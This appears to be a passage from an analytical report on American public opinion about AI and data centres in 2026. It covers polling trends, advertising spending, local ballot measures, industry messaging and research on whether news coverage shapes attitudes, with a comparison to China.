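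The broken promise with the clearest effect was the assurance that beef was safe. When ministers later said the same of modified food, people remembered the beef and distrusted them, though the two products were unrelated. Strauss and Klein had promised benefits, and when these didn't arrive, people were roughly as well off as before, whereas those who believed the assurances about beef had been eating it for years.

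## When promises meet experience: the data-centre dispute of 2026

Most promises about AI will take years to test, but people who live near data centres can already judge some of them. In February 2026 the United States had more than 3,000 working data centres and at least 1,500 in development (Hatfield, 2026, *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*). Companies promised jobs and tax revenue, residents worried about electricity bills and water, and by the summer candidates from both parties were campaigning against data centres. Both sides had money to spend and several pollsters asked the same question more than once, so the dispute offers a rare chance to test how messages affect public opinion outside the laboratory.

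### What companies promised and what residents feared

Meta told local communities to expect thousands of jobs and a larger tax base. It also planned to spend $1 billion on teachers, police and fire services in places where it owned or planned data centres, according to Axios' *The new existential threat to AI*. Build American AI, an advocacy group with ties to AI investors, used online advertisements to ask people to help the country "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home, Transformer reported in *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*.

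In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) reports that Americans worried most about energy use and higher utility costs, which 44% named as a top concern, while 38% named scarce water. In addition, 24% objected that officials approved data centres too secretively, without giving local people enough say.

People saw jobs as both a benefit and a risk of data centres. In a poll for America Is All In (2026), an advocacy coalition, 39% ranked good local jobs among the three most convincing reasons to support a data centre, more than any other reason. But 30% of people aged 18 to 24 named job losses as a top concern, ahead of electricity prices, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*. Data centres employ builders and electricians, but the AI they run may replace other workers.

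It is hard to tell how much of the fear of higher bills came from experience. Electricity prices rose by 6.7% in a year, faster than inflation, but E&E News says the evidence that data centres caused this is mixed, since power companies were also repairing old equipment and dealing with extreme weather. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, ran advertisements saying that data centres across the country were paying their own energy costs. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) quotes a reply from an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, who said that in most cases before regulators, data centres were not covering the cost of new power plants, and that some agreements spread the cost of power lines across all customers.

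People are unhappy about their monthly bills, and they hear an explanation from a neighbour, a news story or a candidate. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill. Many of them had probably never lived near one. Nationally, 89% of existing data centres are within five miles of another, so large parts of the country have none. Messages and experience are hard to separate in this dispute because people used messages to interpret what they had experienced.

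### Who paid for the messages

From January to August 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres in races for governor and Congress. NPR, the American public radio network, calculated this from the records of a company that tracks political advertising, and MPR News published the results in *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Over $22 million supported Republicans and over $21 million supported Democrats. Most of the advertisements argued that data centres got too many tax breaks and pushed up bills.

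Although the totals were nearly equal, Democrats ran 127 separate advertisements and Republicans 67, and more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia. Six of the nine advertisements in that state's race for governor attacked Burt Jones, who lost the Republican nomination in June, so some of the money paid for Republicans to attack each other. POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports a later count of 579 advertisements in closely fought races. Democrats ran almost 80% of them, and virtually all portrayed data centres negatively.

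The industry had been advertising too. Since 2024 the Data Center Coalition had set up groups in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects, and by September 2026 advertisements from five of them had almost 54 million YouTube views in total. One person can account for many views and may look away each time, so the figure does not show how many people watched.

Build American AI announced a larger effort on 31 August, Axios reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The group said it had about $50 million in the bank and would begin a campaign of advertising, research and local organising in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. That sum is close to the $45 million NPR counted, but the two are not comparable because candidates had already spent the $45 million. The group had also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that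 it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect their names, or roughly a dollar each. Typing an address into a web page takes little conviction, so the size of the list reflects the group's budget more than public opinion.

### How quickly opposition grew

Four polling series show a steep rise. They put different questions, so their levels are not comparable, but the change within each one is.

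| Pollster | Opinion | Earlier | Later | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, in Boudreau | Opposes a data centre in the local community | 32% (December 2025) | 58% (September 2026) | 26 |
| POLITICO | Opposes one within three miles of home | 28% (January) | 50% (October) | 22 |
| Pew Research Center | Data centres are mostly bad for nearby quality of life | 30% (January) | 49% (July–August) | 19 |
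| Annenberg | Opposes new data centres in the area | 49% (February–March) | 61% (June–July) | 12 |

All four rose by between two and three points a month, so one pollster's methods are unlikely to explain the result. The Pew Research Center figures come from *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026). More people also doubted the promised benefits, with the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for local jobs rising from 15% to 24%, and for local tax revenue from 12% to 21%.

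The best measurement comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel study. Among the 1,241 people who answered twice, opposition rose by 12.5 points, or between 9 and 16 points allowing for the margin of error. Strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%, while mild opposition fell from 18% to 16%.

People turned against data centres between March and July, but the same people barely changed their view of AI. The share who expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative fell from 42% in the spring to 39% in the summer. Chance could explain that fall, and the margin of error allows for a rise of at most about two points.

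Navigator's polls, by contrast, found that the share of people with an unfavourable view of AI rose from 41% in December 2025 to 51% in September 2026. Both results may be right. Navigator's polling started earlier and ended later than Annenberg's, and it measured whether people liked AI, while Annenberg measured what they expected AI to do. Someone could come to dislike AI because a data centre is being built nearby without changing their view of how it will affect the country.

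In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures, opposition to data centres rose at least as much among Republicans (from 39% to 54%) as among Democrats (from 57% to 69%), even though President Trump vocally supported data centres. This fits poorly with the idea that voters simply follow their party's leader. However, Republican voters were hearing conflicting cues, since Republican candidates were promising to rein in data centres. Pollsters disagree about whether the parties drew closer. A POLITICO poll in July found views becoming more polarised over six months, according to *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026).

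The 12-point rise is close to the immediate effect of the most frightening articles in the framing experiments. Those effects faded when people read nothing more, but opposition to data centres kept growing for most of a year. Something must have kept reinforcing it, whether news coverage, local campaigns, advertisements or monthly bills.

### After the industry's campaign began

Annenberg finished interviewing six weeks before Build American AI announced its campaign, and the Pew Research Center finished three weeks before, so neither survey can show whether the campaign worked. Later polls give no sign that it reversed the trend. POLITICO's October figure of 50% was the highest since it started asking, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* shows a majority of voters still opposed on 23 November, after the election.

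On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres. Lundry, who tracked them all, found that the side in favour of restrictions won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Ohio, one of the campaign's first three states, had 21 of the measures, and voters there backed restrictions in all of them. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the council's decision to rezone land for a data centre, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

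Such votes exaggerate national opposition because they tend to happen where opponents are already organised. But a national exit poll by NBC News found 76% opposed to a data centre in their community, far above POLITICO's 50%. Most of the difference is probably due to the questions and the people asked, since midterm voters are not a cross-section of adults.

The $50 million campaign may still have had an effect. It had two months before the election and also targeted the state legislatures of 2027. Hostile advertisements were running at the same time, so the rise might have been faster without the campaign. To measure its effect, researchers would need polls taken before and after the campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and in similar states where it did not run. Better still, the group could choose at random where to advertise first, as Rick Perry's campaign did in Texas.

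The source of the money may have made it less effective. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted money from an AI super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The survey came from Guardrails Action, which campaigns against that spending, and people can easily tell a pollster that such money would change their vote without acting on it. Still, the result is consistent with the experiments in which people followed their party less after reading that lobbyists had influenced it.

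It is also unclear how many votes the dispute moved. A survey paid for by OpenAI randomly split its sample between two versions of a question about this. In one half, 57% said that candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote "a lot" or "some". In the other half, people were first asked whether these positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. The first version implied that the positions had mattered by asking how much they did. According to Lundry, only 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote. Lundry thinks the election was mainly about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of that issue people could see and vote against.

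### Payments, guarantees and distrust

Cost does not seem to be the only reason residents oppose data centres. In October Trump suggested that companies pay communities a "dividend". Around the same time, a poll asked 2,500 registered voters what single cash payment they would accept for a data centre near their home. Most said that no amount would be enough, Heatmap News reports in *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000.

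Some of these people might accept a real cheque, since they gave up nothing by refusing a hypothetical one. But when a developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, proposed payments of $10,000, residents compared them to a bribe. An offer that large can also make people who had not worried about the project wonder what is wrong with it if the developer has to pay them.

Local interests matter, though. In the poll by America Is All In, 43% supported and 34% opposed building data centres in the United States, while 35% supported and 44% opposed building one in their own community. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters evenly split on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% opposed them in their own town. The same voters answered all three questions, having heard the same news, so the difference in their answers reflects how close to them the data centres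 would be.

Distrust helps explain why promises of benefits did so little to offset this. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes distrust of large technology companies that crosses party lines. In March 2026 the companies signed voluntary agreements with Trump to build or supply their own electricity. According to Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), only 15% of voters thought the voluntary commitment was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. These voters may have liked the promise and still wanted it enforced.

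### Is it a marketing problem?

A week after the election, TechRadar published *'Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'*, a reply to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt had told Axios that AI companies talk about the negatives without the positives, and that people focus on the negatives. Sam Altman had made a similar complaint in August, as Free Press Journal reported in *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. TechRadar's writer, Eric Hal Schwartz, answered that millions of people had used chatbots themselves and could appreciate the benefits while disliking the rest.

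Some evidence supports Schmidt's view. When pollsters for the Rainey Center told voters that modern data centres recycle their water, net support rose by 31 points. Many people also have room to learn, since CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few claimed in June to know a lot about the subject. But a company's advertisement, unlike a pollster's reassurance about water, has to compete with opponents who will ask about electricity.

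Comparing people by AI use and age is a better test of the argument. If people dislike AI because they don't know its benefits, those who use it most should like it most and object least to data centres. The table shows the Annenberg Public Policy Center's results.

| Group | Expects AI's impact on the country to be negative, June–July | Opposes local data centres, February–March | Opposes local data centres, June–July |
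|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use in the past month | 54% | 53% | 64% |
| Used AI once to a few times | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 29% | 48% | 60% |
| Aged 18–29 | 47% | 58% | 70% |
| Aged 30–49 | 42% | 52% | 60% |
| Aged 50–64 | 40% | 45% | 58% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 41% | 57% |

Frequent users are more hopeful about AI, even after Annenberg's researchers control for age, party, education and income. Yet they oppose local data centres almost as much as people who never use AI. Among frequent users, 60% oppose a data centre near home and 29% expect AI to do the country more harm than good, so at least 31% oppose one without expecting that harm. They already know from experience what AI can do, so better marketing of its uses would only repeat what they know.

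Age is an even bigger problem for Schmidt. Young adults use AI more than people over 65, so they should be less negative if use alone determined outlook. Applying the rates in the first three rows to each group's level of use would give 38% negative among the young and 42% among the old, but the actual figures are 47% and 30%. Young people may be gloomier because they have longer to live with AI's effects and many are looking for the entry-level jobs that company heads have said AI will eliminate.

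In Navigator's figures, people under 55 were split almost evenly on AI (47% favourable, 46% unfavourable), while those aged 55 and over were clearly negative (36% favourable, 56% unfavourable). The under-55 group is much broader than Annenberg's under-30s, and opinion within it differed widely by sex, with 58% of men favourable compared with 36% of women. A young man may also enjoy using a chatbot today but expect AI to damage the country over the next ten years.

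Schwartz's reply is more convincing than Schmidt's claim, but "understand" is too strong a word. Most people don't know how chatbots work, and few say they know much about data centres. They do understand their own position, including what they pay for electricity and whether anyone asked them before the council voted. An industry can change that position by paying for power lines or giving residents a say, and can then advertise that it has done so. Axios reports that advocates of data centres are counting on such terms. But it also reports that Republicans and the heads of AI companies admitted in private that they could not find a message to shift opinion fast enough.

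Schmidt and Altman complain that the industry frightened people by talking about extinction and unemployment. They may be right about that, since the experiments show that fearful messages can move opinion. But an executive who believes the warnings can't reasonably treat them as a marketing mistake.

### Does coverage lead opinion or follow it?

Candidates' advertisements seem mostly to have followed opinion on data centres. The number mentioning data centres grew from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August. By March, when few such advertisements had appeared, half of Annenberg's participants already opposed local data centres. In May, Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten were opposed. Politicians also changed course. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had boasted about a $20 billion Amazon project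 but later imposed strict conditions on developers. The advertisements could still have strengthened views that voters already held, and their timing does not show whether news coverage came before public opposition.

The best evidence that news can lead public discussion comes from an experiment. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. A few outlets at a time agreed to report on the same broad policy area, such as immigration or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for the stories to run. Then they compared what people across the country posted on Twitter in the two weeks. Because the timing was random, neither public interest nor outside events could have determined which week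 the stories ran.

Over a week, the stories added posts equal to about 63% of a normal day's discussion of the subject, or roughly 9% more per day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved about two percentage points towards the view in the articles. So a few small outlets can increase discussion of a subject and slightly change the opinions people express. But people who post about politics are only part of the public, and the researchers counted posts rather than surveying a fixed group of people. The experiment makes it plausible that local reporting spread the data-centre dispute, but much less plausible that reporting alone moved opposition by 12 points.

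In another experiment, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan randomly gave some households a free subscription to *The Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times* before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. *Does the Media Matter?* (2009) reports no effect on people's knowledge or stated opinions, although readers of either newspaper became more likely to support the Democrat. The estimates were imprecise, and the newspaper's slant seems to have mattered less than receiving a newspaper at all.

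Long-term research on AI has mostly tracked media coverage without also tracking public attitudes. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles. Discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009 and remained more hopeful than fearful, but worries about losing control of AI and about its effect on work grew. Despite its title, the paper measured what one newspaper printed, and readers' views may have differed.

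To find out whether news coverage or public opinion changes first, researchers need frequent measures of both. They can then check whether this month's coverage helps predict next month's opinion, after accounting for this month's opinion, and whether the reverse is true. Stuart Soroka, Dominik Stecula and Christopher Wlezien (2015) did this for the American economy with 30,000 news stories from 30 years, and found that coverage and public opinion influenced each other. The Pew Research Center has asked its main question about AI only a handful of times since 2021, too seldom for such an analysis. Even with monthly polls, an event such as a jump in electricity prices could affect the news first and the public a few weeks later, making it look as if the news had changed public opinion.

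Mazur's idea that the amount of coverage itself increases opposition fits data centres, but it doesn't explain why views of AI stayed the same in Annenberg's panel, even though AI was also constantly in the news.

### Why people in China are more hopeful

China is the obvious example for anyone who thinks the media determine attitudes, because its government controls the news and promotes AI. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, people in China were more than twice as likely as Americans to say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The public relations company Edelman found a similar gap in its 2025 *Trust Barometer*, with 72% of people in China and 32% in the United States saying they trusted AI.

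Media control can't be the whole reason. Indonesia's press is much freer than China's, and Indonesians were almost as positive in the Ipsos survey. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* and found that 57% in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Those emerging economies have very different kinds of media.

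Economic growth fits this pattern better. Adjusted for inflation, output per person has grown more than tenfold in China since 1990 and by about two-thirds in the United States. A promise that AI will bring prosperity therefore resembles what people in China have already experienced, while many Americans can remember factories closing. Trust in government also differs. In Edelman's surveys, it is over 80% in China and about 40% in the United States, and people who expect the state to control a technology have less reason to fear it.

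Those trust figures need caution, because people in China may not feel free to criticise the government to a pollster. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) gave Chinese participants a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, which let them hide their view of any single one. Support for the government was about 25 points lower than when participants were asked directly. AI is a less dangerous subject, but the government's enthusiasm for it could make some people reluctant to complain.

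The three explanations also overlap, since a government that controls the news can influence how much people trust it and how well they think the economy is doing. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by giving a random group of students in Beijing free tools to get around internet censorship for 18 months. Access alone changed almost nothing, because few students used it to read foreign news. When the researchers also encouraged some students to read it for a while, those students kept reading it afterwards, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's growth.

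Censorship therefore affected students' beliefs, but lifting it did not change those beliefs until somebody gave the students a reason to look at what had been censored. The experiment was not about AI, but if trust and hopes for growth support Chinese optimism about AI, the media could be influencing that optimism without publishing any misleading stories about the technology. Chinese residents also have no equivalent of the vote in Wilmington, so outsiders would find it much harder to see the same dislike of a data centre there.
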